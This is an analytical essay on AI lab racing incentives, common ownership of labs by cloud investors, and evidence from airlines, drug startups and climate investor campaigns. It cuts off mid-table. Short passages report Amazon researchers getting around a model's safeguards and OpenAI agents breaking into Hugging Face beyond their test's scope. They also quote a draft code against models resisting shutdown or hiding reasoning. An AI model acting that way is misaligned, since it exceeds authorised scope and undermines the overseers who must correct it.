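Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between restraint by one lab and a rule common to all of them. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing to safety research, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

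Going slowly helps because it gives safety research more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a large commercial prize. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

The labs go too fast for two reasons. Each counts only the damage to itself from the risk it creates, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in risk that one more month of delay must bring before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the hurdle is

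N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule the hurdle is only r, because some lab will win the prize however slowly they all go. With three labs, the racing hurdle is 8.3% a month and the common rule's is 0.25%. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference.

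When three labs race, they spend half their computing on capability research and finish takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during it. The common rule that is best for the labs as a group would cut that research to 0.06% of computing, stretch takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If one lab adopts the same limit alone, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of computing. The risk then falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. If one lab instead limits itself to 5% or 10% of its computing, it achieves 28% to 30% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if all three labs kept to it.

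Shareholders don't appear in the paper, but its formulas can be used to work out what different holdings would be worth. The table below extends the model and is not one of the paper's results. Each holding is worth 100 when all three labs race.

| What the labs do | Risk of catastrophe | Owns only A | 15% of A and 5% of B | Equal stakes in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 75% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
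| Only A slows down | 57% | 79 | 112 | 168 |
| All follow the common rule | 6% | 332 | 332 | 332 |
| A breaks the rule, the others keep it | 39% | 469 | 380 | 232 |

An investor that owns only A would lose a fifth of its money if A slowed down alone, because A's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. An investor with equal stakes in all three labs would gain two-thirds from the same slowdown, since it earns the same whichever lab wins. This is the strongest argument for multi-lab investors as a force for safety, because they can support restraint that a single-lab investor would have to oppose.

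Every investor in the table would like a common rule, but some would also like the lab they own more of to break it. The investor with 15% of A and 5% of B would gain about 15% if A secretly returned to full speed, even though the risk of catastrophe would rise from 6% to 39%. Only the investor with equal stakes would lose if A did this. Most of the large technology companies have lopsided stakes, so they may not police such a rule at the lab they own more of.

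Most multi-lab investors don't own part of every lab. Many funds hold stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but in no other frontier lab. In this model, each of the three labs creates a third of the risk, so if two kept to the limit and the third didn't slow at all, the risk would be about 39%. An investor that could restrain two labs would get about half the benefit of restraining all three, and much more than it would get from restraining one.

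These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the paper can't show that competition for a prize is why real labs move fast. The paper's common rule is also the best one for the labs, not for society, because the calculation leaves out customers and any harm to people outside the labs.

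The case for one lab's restraint is weaker when the risk is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If A alone slowed down, the investor with equal stakes would gain only about 6%, and the investor with 15% of A and 5% of B would lose about 3%. This is again a rough extension of the model.

Investors might find it easier to ask labs to do more safety research than to ask them to slow down. In the model this helps, but the labs offset part of the benefit by racing harder, because each month of haste becomes less dangerous. If all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same increase would reduce the risk to about 4%.

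### When two labs could slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a speed once and keeps to it. Real labs watch each other and can change course, so they may be able to hold back without being forced to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would do this. Calls in September 2026 for labs to slow down together prompted the question.

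In the model, each firm can set its speed at any moment, anywhere from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. When either firm's does, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

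The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how much disaster risk the firms would run by racing.

| Level of risk | What the firms can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | race |
| λ between the two limits | either race or keep pace with safety research |
| λ above (1 − g)α | keep pace with safety research, since constant racing no longer pays |

When the firms keep pace, the leader waits for the other to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. In the middle range, each firm will keep pace or race, whichever it expects the other to do.

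One of the paper's examples has a risk of 0.9, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the two limits at 0.5 and 1. Relative to its current rate of profit, each firm's future is worth 0.40 if both keep pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both would be 16% better off holding back. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races on gets only 0.340, so neither firm can reach the better outcome by going first.

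An investor with equal stakes in both firms would want both to hold back whenever the risk was in this middle range. The paper doesn't cover such an investor, but its model suggests that the investor might need less leverage than in Gan's model. It would only have to convince each firm that the other would hold back, and then neither would want to race.

Convincing the labs would be hard if they could hide their work from each other. When new capabilities stay secret, a firm can speed up unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed, six months of secrecy allow a lead equal to three months' work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle range, firms will hold back only if the period of secrecy is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it. An investor with information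 rights at both labs could in principle do the same, but OpenAI has said it would withhold confidential information from this kind of investor.

Armstrong and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other. The two results seem to differ because of what a team can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can only respond by cutting them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, and the fear of this keeps both slow. The second model is closer to how labs compete, except perhaps near the end of a race, when there may be no time to respond.

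### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

It would be natural to expect labs to become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not. Two players, which could be countries or companies, are each deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI first. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, and the player that went second gets a share S of that. If it isn't, both players lose D, whoever deployed it. Deploying costs I. The expected payoffs are

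first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The disaster takes the same amount from both, so it drops out when a player compares going first with going second. A player will want to go first once V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

and D appears nowhere in this expression.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player $2 trillion, and the second player gets nothing. Each player will rush to deploy once the AI is worth more than $125 billion. But deploying also carries an expected disaster loss of $400 billion for the player that deploys, so it is worth the risk to that player only if the AI is worth more than $625 billion. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster would raise the second figure to $1,125 billion but leave the first at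 $125 billion.

The result depends on the bleak assumption that if one player waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting can lead the rival to wait too, and a greater risk does make restraint more likely. Tan himself cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players can agree before the race starts, and cooperation can last if they would lose more from a disaster than they would gain from going first. So the size of the disaster matters when a lab's caution can change what its rivals do, but it may not matter otherwise.

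Tan finds that the rush would disappear if the two players shared the prize equally. An investor with equal stakes in both labs gets the same whichever one deploys, so it only has to decide whether deploying is worth the risk. Suppose instead that an investor owns 15% of A and 5% of B. If it believes that B will deploy anyway, it would rather A deployed, because the disaster is equally likely either way and it would get 15% of the prize instead of 5%. Tan doesn't discuss owners, but extending his argument to them suggests that a small stake in a rival encourages less caution than the Armstrong model implies.

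Tan's model also gives a reason not to slow the most careful lab. If one player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, going first would reduce its expected loss from a disaster by 5% of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy however little the AI was worth. An investor who thought Anthropic safer than its rivals could reason the same way and oppose any delay that applied to Anthropic alone. But every lab's backers can think their own lab is the safest, and if they all do, the race speeds up.

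### How much managers would care about a rival's profits

What a common owner wants matters only if the lab's managers take it into account. Economists have a standard formula for this, from Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*. It assumes that managers try to please their shareholders in proportion to each one's control over the company. The weight that A's managers give to a dollar of B's profit, compared with a dollar of A's own, is then

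(sum over A's owners of control share in A × cash-flow share in B) / (sum over A's owners of control share in A × cash-flow share in A)

Suppose a founder owns 50% of A, an investor owns 15% of A and 5% of B, and many small shareholders with no stake in B own the rest of A. If votes are proportional to shares, only the investor adds to the numerator, which is 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 for the founder plus 0.15 × 0.15 for the investor, or 0.2725, because the small shareholders add almost nothing. The weight is 0.0075 / 0.2725, or about 0.03.

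With that weight, A's managers would give up a dollar of A's profit only if B gained more than $36. In the earlier example, where a safety measure cost A $10 billion and sent $6 billion of it to B, they would treat the cost as about $9.8 billion, so the investor's stake in B would hardly affect their decision.

If the investor's shares had no vote, its control share would be zero and so would the weight. This is roughly the position of Amazon and Google, which hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock. Even if Amazon's shares did vote, the weight that Anthropic's managers gave to OpenAI's profit would be only about 0.04, because of the founders' control. This estimate uses the holdings and votes described earlier and treats the shareholders other than Amazon, Google and the founders as small.

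The formula gives a very different answer if A has no founder and all its other shareholders are tiny. Only the wishes of the investor with 15% then count, and the weight is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33. It seems doubtful that managers would completely ignore the owners of the other 85%. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, acknowledges that economists have not settled how ownership turns into control. Vravosinos (2023), in *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition*, thinks the standard formula has important deficiencies and replaces it with bargaining among shareholders, which can lead to opposite policy conclusions.

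The formula also covers only what managers do to please voting shareholders. A cloud company that refuses to promise a lab more chips unless the lab accepts a common rule is using a different kind of power, which might work even if the company's weight in the formula is zero. But the formula does suggest that owning shares in several labs is unlikely to slow them down by itself, so somebody would have to ask them to slow down.

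### What else common owners might want

An owner that gains when labs compete less on speed also gains when they compete less on other things, such as price. Suppose A could earn an extra $1 billion by cutting its prices, and B would lose $1.5 billion as a result. An investor with equal stakes in both would prefer that A didn't cut its prices, for the same reason it would prefer that A didn't rush out a model to beat B. If A kept its prices up, customers would pay more and be no safer.

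Quality, including safety, could also suffer. In Tsoy's model, a common owner has less reason to pay for the kind of safety that wins customers from rivals. So the same investor might favor a limit on the most dangerous research at all the labs but have little enthusiasm for ordinary safety improvements at each one.

What a common owner asks for therefore matters. Gan distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that such standards would always be harmless. Slower research would free computing for today's customers but make them wait longer for better AI models, and one cannot determine from his model whether they would be better off overall. Whether investors may lawfully press several competitors at once is a separate question.

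Common owners may also want every lab to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with the risk at 0.3 instead of 0.9, each firm's future is worth about 0.43 if both race and 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research, so an investor with stakes in both would prefer that they race. If a better model mostly takes customers from other labs, an owner of several labs gains little from speed and has good reason to want less of it. If it mostly brings new money into the industry, the owner gains from progress at all of them. Nvidia has an additional reason to want all the labs to keep expanding, because it sells chips.

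Such an owner would probably tolerate more risk than the public would before favoring restraint, since an owner who held only labs would not bear the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also leave this harm out of their model, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account.

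## Investors that also build competing models

Google (Gemini), Amazon (Nova) and Microsoft (MAI) sell their own AI models. A fund with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic gets only a share of what either lab gains at the other's expense, but Google keeps everything that Gemini gains. When one of these companies asks a lab it has funded to slow down, it is making that request of a competitor.

### When the lost customers go to the investor

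Suppose Google persuades Anthropic to delay a model, and the delay costs Anthropic $10 billion. Google bears 13.4% of that loss through its shares, so it gains overall if more than 13.4% of the lost business goes to Gemini. The table shows the effect on Google in billions of dollars, using invented percentages for the business that goes to Gemini.

| What happens | Google's Anthropic shares | Gemini | Total |
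|---|---|---|---|
| Claude is late, and no customers go to Gemini | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |
| Claude is late, and 10% of the loss goes to Gemini | −1.34 | +1.00 | −0.34 |
| Claude is late, and 20% of the loss goes to Gemini | −1.34 | +2.00 | +0.66 |
| Both are late, and Gemini also loses $10bn | −1.34 | −10.00 | −11.34 |

Owning a whole product matters much more here than owning part of a rival lab. If Anthropic lost $10 billion in value and OpenAI gained all of it, Amazon would make only $0.5 billion on its 5% of OpenAI and lose $1.46 billion on its Anthropic shares. Amazon would break even if its own Nova models gained only about 15% of the $10 billion. Microsoft, which owns an estimated 1.3% of Anthropic, would break even if its MAI models gained 1.3%.

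The real diversion rates aren't public. Google's is probably the highest of the three, since it sells Gemini to many of the business customers Anthropic wants, as Lichtenberg notes. Microsoft's models are newer. It launched seven in June 2026, according to SAMexpert's *Not a Divorce, a Hedge*, and says people in its own blind tests preferred one of them to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft also offers Claude in its Copilot products, so it can put its own models in front of some of Anthropic's customers.

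The cloud business gives these companies a reason to keep selling Claude. Amazon collects a fee when a customer buys Claude through its marketplace, and loses that fee if the customer leaves for another cloud. If the customer switches to Nova, its own model, Amazon keeps the whole payment but must pay to run the model. Most of what Anthropic pays for computing is fixed, so a short delay would hardly affect it.

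Gemini's gains also make an accident at Anthropic less costly to Google, so Google could oppose a delay that would save Anthropic much more than it cost. Amazon might do the same at OpenAI. Suppose the $10 billion delay would prevent an expected loss of $15 billion at Anthropic. If Gemini gains 20% of whatever Anthropic loses, Google gains $0.66 billion from the delay but gives up an expected $0.99 billion from the accident.

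Google has a much stronger incentive to prevent an accident at Anthropic if the accident would also hurt Gemini, for example by bringing restrictions on all advanced models. Suppose that, besides the expected loss of $15 billion at Anthropic, there were an expected loss of $5 billion at Gemini. Preventing both would be worth about $7 billion to Google, far more than to a fund with the same stake in Anthropic and no models of its own.

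### Why a lab may distrust the request

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes a more general version of this problem. A company can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its rivals' costs more. One of the paper's examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which does the most harm to the companies that rely most on labor.

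Safety testing could work the same way. Suppose a new test adds $1 to a small lab's cost of serving each customer for an hour, but only 20 cents to the cost of a large company that spreads the expense over more customers. If the lab raises its price by $1, the large company can do the same and earn 80 cents more per customer each hour. The large company profits even if the lab stays in business, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

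A delay would be an especially effective way to hurt Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Yeni Şafak also reports that Anthropic has warned investors its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals.

The lab's problem is that an honest request and a self-serving one can look the same. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw. An investor with no models of its own asks for a delay whenever there is a flaw, and asks by mistake in 2% of the other cases. When it asks, the chance that the model is flawed is

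0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 85%

Now suppose that an investor with a competing model asks in 20% of the cases where there is no flaw, because a delay would help its own sales. The chance falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%

The lab would be right to take the second investor less seriously, even on the occasions when that investor had found something dangerous.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic, according to Dagens PS's *Amazon-chefen varnade Vita huset*, a Swedish summary of Fortune's reporting. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the flaw in a call with the White House. Within days of the release, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

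Dagens PS describes this as Amazon warning about a competitor. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the method had exposed only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find. It also cites The Information's report that the government was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI companies. A company trying to raise a rival's costs would want a restriction that applied only to that rival.

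But there are good reasons to doubt that Amazon intended this. Jassy already had the call in his calendar, according to *Ett telefonsamtal från största investeraren utlöste Anthropics kris* (Colliander, 2026). Reuters' source said other technology leaders had also raised concerns that week. Amazon wouldn't confirm the conversation, but said governments often ask it about security risks. Amazon also had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and would have lost money on a long shutdown unless Nova picked up a good part of the lost business. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

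Amazon may simply have found a real problem and reported it. But because it sells Nova, outsiders can't easily rule out the other explanation.

AI labs face the same suspicion when they propose slowing down together. They have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption to do so, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

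### What Anthropic says about its partners

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", Lichtenberg reports. In an earlier draft, Anthropic said the partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

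Anthropic's warning about computing power is the most relevant to safety demands. It says the cloud companies may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". OpenAI is one such customer of Amazon. CNA reports that Anthropic expects a shortage of computing power to be the main limit on how much advanced AI anyone can sell.

Suppose Google refused to promise Anthropic more chips until a model passed a safety test. Google could use those chips for Gemini in the meantime, so it would lose little by withholding them. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also give Anthropic less reason to believe that Google's motive was safety.

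The cloud companies also handle a large part of Anthropic's sales. Their marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 48% in the first half of 2026, and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $16 billion in the first half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which implies that the marketplaces' share fell to about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic may be getting a little less dependent on its competitors to reach customers, although one quarter is weak evidence. It is also leasing chips directly and moving into dedicated data centers, according to CNA.

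Anthropic warns that the cloud companies could favor their own models, Hindustan Times reports. Amazon, for example, offers a service that automatically chooses a model for each task, according to Ferra.ru's *Amazon вложила миллиарды в двух главных ИИ-конкурентов. И считает это нормальным* (2026). If Amazon tilted that choice toward its own Nova models, Anthropic might struggle to prove it.

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, has called such conflicts deep, but Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, sees nothing unusual in them. According to Ferra.ru, he said in April 2026 that Amazon had known since 2006 that it couldn't build every technology itself and would have to work with competitors. Oracle, a major rival, sells its services on Amazon's platform. Garman added that customers want the best models and would go to a competitor such as Microsoft if Amazon didn't offer them.

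Garman's reply is convincing about ordinary business, because a cloud company that mistreated the rivals it hosts would lose both the rivals and their customers. But Amazon can sell Oracle's services without inspecting Oracle's unreleased products or asking Oracle to postpone them. An investor in Anthropic that took safety seriously would have to do both.

Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that the cross-holdings have weakened competition and that regulators should make the companies unwind them. Sharma's worry that the cloud companies and the labs compete too little is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's complaint.

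Selling the stakes wouldn't remove the conflict over safety. Without its Anthropic shares, Google would still supply Anthropic's chips and sell Gemini, and it would profit if even 1% of the business Anthropic lost went to Gemini. With the shares, Google profits only if more than 13.4% of that business goes to Gemini. The stake gives Google a reason to want Anthropic to do well, and a bigger stake would strengthen that reason.

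### Judging a model without learning how to copy it

To judge whether a model is safe, an investor needs to know what the model can do, how the lab trained it and where its safeguards fail. This information would also be useful to a competitor. Months before a model's release, for example, a test of its hacking ability could show a competitor how well the model can program.

Venture firms deal with conflicts by assigning different partners to rival investments. This is harder for a company that builds models, because its own developers are often the people best able to judge a rival's model. Google could hire a separate team to evaluate Anthropic's models, but Anthropic would have to trust that nothing the team learned reached Gemini's developers.

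Sharing test results might also cause legal trouble. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that his staff talk "every single day" about companies sharing information and collaborating in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to "creative solutions" but didn't say whether they could include sharing for safety.

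An independent evaluator could get around much of this. The evaluator would examine the model inside the lab and tell the investor only whether it had passed an agreed test. In the earlier example, a request from a competing investor meant a 36% chance that the model was flawed. Suppose an evaluator confirms 90% of real flaws and wrongly confirms 10% of imaginary ones. If it backs the request, the chance rises to

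(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1) = 83%

where 0.18 is the proportion of all models that have no flaw but draw a request anyway. The lab would then have almost as much reason to listen as if the investor had no models to sell.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will give evaluators this access whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

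*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) counts an outside checker as independent only if the organization it checks neither pays it nor can give it orders, even if the checker works inside the building. The paper adds that, at most labs, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish what they find, but can't stop anything.

An investor could supply the missing power by making new money or chips depend on the evaluator's verdict. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest contracts that give an outsider the right to stop a model, though they think labs should start by publishing who holds that power now. If Google paid the evaluator's fee, Anthropic's evaluator would be working for Anthropic's competitor, so a fund that several labs and investors paid into would be safer.

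Evaluators can't keep everything secret, however. If an investor hears that a model has failed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, it learns that the model exists, roughly how capable it is and that its release may slip. Google could use that to decide when to release the next version of Gemini. The evaluator could reveal less by waiting to report the failure until the lab was ready to launch, but a delay would hurt the lab more by then.

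### Whether the investors follow the same rules

A lab that receives a safety demand from a competitor can ask whether the competitor's own models would meet it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can all cite published safety rules in reply. In May 2024 they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised to set a limit on the risks it would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that limit.

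Google published its Frontier Safety Framework that month, and Amazon and Microsoft published similar frameworks in February 2025. All three cover models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Google's and Amazon's also cover AI that could automate AI research, and Microsoft's covers AI that could act with a high degree of autonomy.

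The companies wrote these frameworks for the models they develop themselves. Their known conditions on investments in other labs concern revenue and computing capacity. Microsoft and OpenAI did once have a safety rule that applied to both of them. In October 2023, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve any model above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4, before either company deployed it. OpenAI had less reason to see this requirement as an attack by a competitor, because Microsoft needed the same approval.

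Microsoft's newest rules again cover its own models. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that builds the MAI models, published a draft code of conduct and invited six weeks of public comment. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the draft's four constraints: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorization, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors.

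The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July went well beyond the scope of their test. If Microsoft made its code a condition for selling other companies' models on its cloud, OpenAI would have to show that the models it supplied didn't behave this way. OpenAI could then ask Microsoft to show the same for MAI. Part of the code already appears in Anthropic's published rules, which forbid its models to resist being shut down.

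Rosenbacke and colleagues think the rule about shutdown is right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify who decides to shut a model down. They want companies to name that person, say when the arrangement took effect, publish figures such as how many decisions changed after someone objected, and show that they have used or tested the power to stop. They would ask companies that build AI and companies that fund it the same questions, word for word. Microsoft does both, so it would have to answer the questions itself before it could comfortably ask them of OpenAI.

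When a rule is expensive for the investor, following it alongside the lab is good evidence of sincerity. In the first example, Google would lose about $11 billion by delaying Gemini along with Claude, so it would hardly request the delay to gain $0.66 billion. The evidence is weaker if the rule costs the investor much less than it costs the lab, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory. Many safety rules also apply only above a certain level of capability. If Amazon applied such a rule to both Nova and Claude, and only Claude reached the threshold, Amazon would follow the same rule as Anthropic at no cost.

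## What happened when common owners pressed other industries

Investors owned shares in competing companies long before AI labs existed. Economists call this common ownership and have argued for a decade about whether it changes how companies behave. Some of these investors have also asked companies to stop harming the public, which is closer to asking an AI lab to be careful.

### Airline fares

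BlackRock, Vanguard and other big fund managers own large stakes in most major US airlines, so they gain little when one airline cuts fares to take passengers from another. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) tested whether passengers paid more as a result.

They treated each US route as a separate market and measured common ownership on it by adding up

w × s₁ × s₂

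for each airline paired with each of its rivals. Here s₁ and s₂ are the two airlines' percentage shares of the route, and w is the weight the first airline's managers would give to the second's profits under Salop and O'Brien's formula. If two airlines each carry half the passengers and each gives the other a weight of 0.3, the measure is 2 × 0.3 × 50 × 50, or 1,500.

Fares on the average route were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, so the investors probably hadn't just bought into airlines whose routes were becoming more popular.

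BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager, allowed a cleaner test of how common ownership affects airfares. The deal combined two huge portfolios for reasons that had little to do with airlines, and it increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. By this test, common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12%.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that market shares, not common owners, produced this result. The measure multiplies market shares by a measure of ownership, so it can change even when no investor buys or sells stock. If the market shares of the airlines in the example went from 50% each to 80% and 20%, the measure would fall from 1,500 to 960. Fares and market shares move together for many reasons unrelated to common ownership, such as an airline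 giving up on a route that loses money.

To separate the effect of ownership from that of market shares, they recalculated the measure with invented owners and real market shares, and it still predicted fares. It did not predict fares when they used real owners and invented market shares. The original result also became much weaker when they assumed that shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline. That assumption matters because at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters between 2001 and 2014.

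Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the recalculation was faulty. The version meant to hold market shares fixed still varies with them, because the data don't cover the same airlines on every route throughout the period. The dispute is about whether common ownership affected fares at all, so the 3% to 7% estimate is a poor basis for predictions about AI labs.

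The two camps also disagree about how an investor's wishes would affect airline fares. A paper presented at an FTC seminar argues that managers' pay would first have to reflect those wishes. Azar and colleagues think common owners may not need to do anything, because managers generally find it easier not to fight their competitors, and an investor with stakes across the industry has no reason to make them.

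### Drug startups

Venture investors in drug companies resemble the funds that back AI labs more closely than airline shareholders like BlackRock do. BlackRock mostly buys its airline shares from other investors, but a venture firm gives a startup new money and can refuse to give it more.

Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, examined what investors with stakes in rival companies do when one of those companies falls behind another. Their data covered 1,045 drugs in the first phase of human trials, 481 US startups and 764 venture firms between 2015 and 2018, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How common ownership of start-ups improves innovation efficiency*. They reported in an earlier draft that 39% of startups shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

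Researchers looked at how a drug startup responded after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two companies shared an investor, the startup was less likely to develop its own drug further or get new venture funding. Some investors kept their stake in the lagging startup and steered it toward drugs that didn't overlap with the leader's, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The investors seem to have had two motives. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which suggests they wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where the startups used similar technology and had few other competitors, which suggests they wanted to protect the leader's profits. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the practice probably benefited society overall.

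A shared investor also knows more about both drugs than an outsider does. It may drop the second drug because the first looks better, whether or not the two would have competed for patients.

The economist Mario Leccese found something different in his own study of startups that share a venture investor with a competitor. Startups that the shared investor funded second raised more capital than startups with no such link, and were more likely to get further funding. Those it funded first did worse, unless it had backed both in the same year. So common owners seem to move money between competitors, but it isn't clear that the laggard always loses.

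### Carbon emissions and Climate Action 100+

In both of those industries, investors were looking after their own profits. Climate campaigns are a better guide to what happens when common owners ask companies to reduce harm to everyone else.

Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, studied BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds. Records of the companies these managers had contacted showed that they focused on large emitters in which they held big stakes. Among companies in MSCI's stock indexes, those in which the three owned more later emitted less. This link grew stronger in later years, as the managers made public commitments on the environment.

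A company can also lower its emissions by selling a dirty plant. In a study of US factories, Duchin, Gao and Xu found that companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to owners under less pressure, and that pollution at the plants didn't fall afterward. Some of the reduction that Azar, Duro and colleagues measured may therefore have come from companies selling plants rather than polluting less.

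Investors launched Climate Action 100+ in 2017 to jointly press the largest emitters. Members asked companies to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, make their boards accountable for climate risk, and disclose more. BlackRock and State Street joined in 2020, but Vanguard never did. By 2023 about three-quarters of the companies on the group's list had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050, but far fewer had changed their investment plans to match.

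In 2020, BP went further than most oil companies by promising to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. A year earlier, it had supported a resolution from members of the investor coalition Climate Action 100+. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023, while its shares lagged behind those of other oil companies. In February 2025 it dropped the target altogether, as the hedge fund Elliott built up a stake of nearly 5% and pressed for higher profits. Elliott, with a large investment in BP, had more effect on the company's output than the coalition, whose members held shares across the industry.

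The coalition was shrinking by then. In 2023 it told members to go beyond seeking disclosure and press companies to carry out their plans. JPMorgan's fund management arm and State Street left in February 2024, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting and in talking to companies.

The managers also risked losing customers. In 2021 Texas barred state bodies from doing business with companies that shunned fossil fuels, and it later blacklisted BlackRock. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the company regained the state's approval. Texas took BlackRock off the list in 2025. The company gave $30 million to train electricians and is investing in Texas data centers and the gas plants that power them.

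### The Texas coal case

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and two more states joined later. The states say the three asset managers agreed to use their stakes in nine listed coal producers to make the companies mine less coal, and that this raised prices and the managers' own profits. Together the managers owned about 25% to 34% of seven of the producers, and 8% and 11% of the other two.

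The states rely on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying or using a company's stock where the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". A single investor can violate it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so for that claim the states must show that the managers acted together.

The *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas gives the states' figures for the two coal markets at issue.

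| Change from 2019 to 2022 | Price | Output of the listed producers | Output of private producers |
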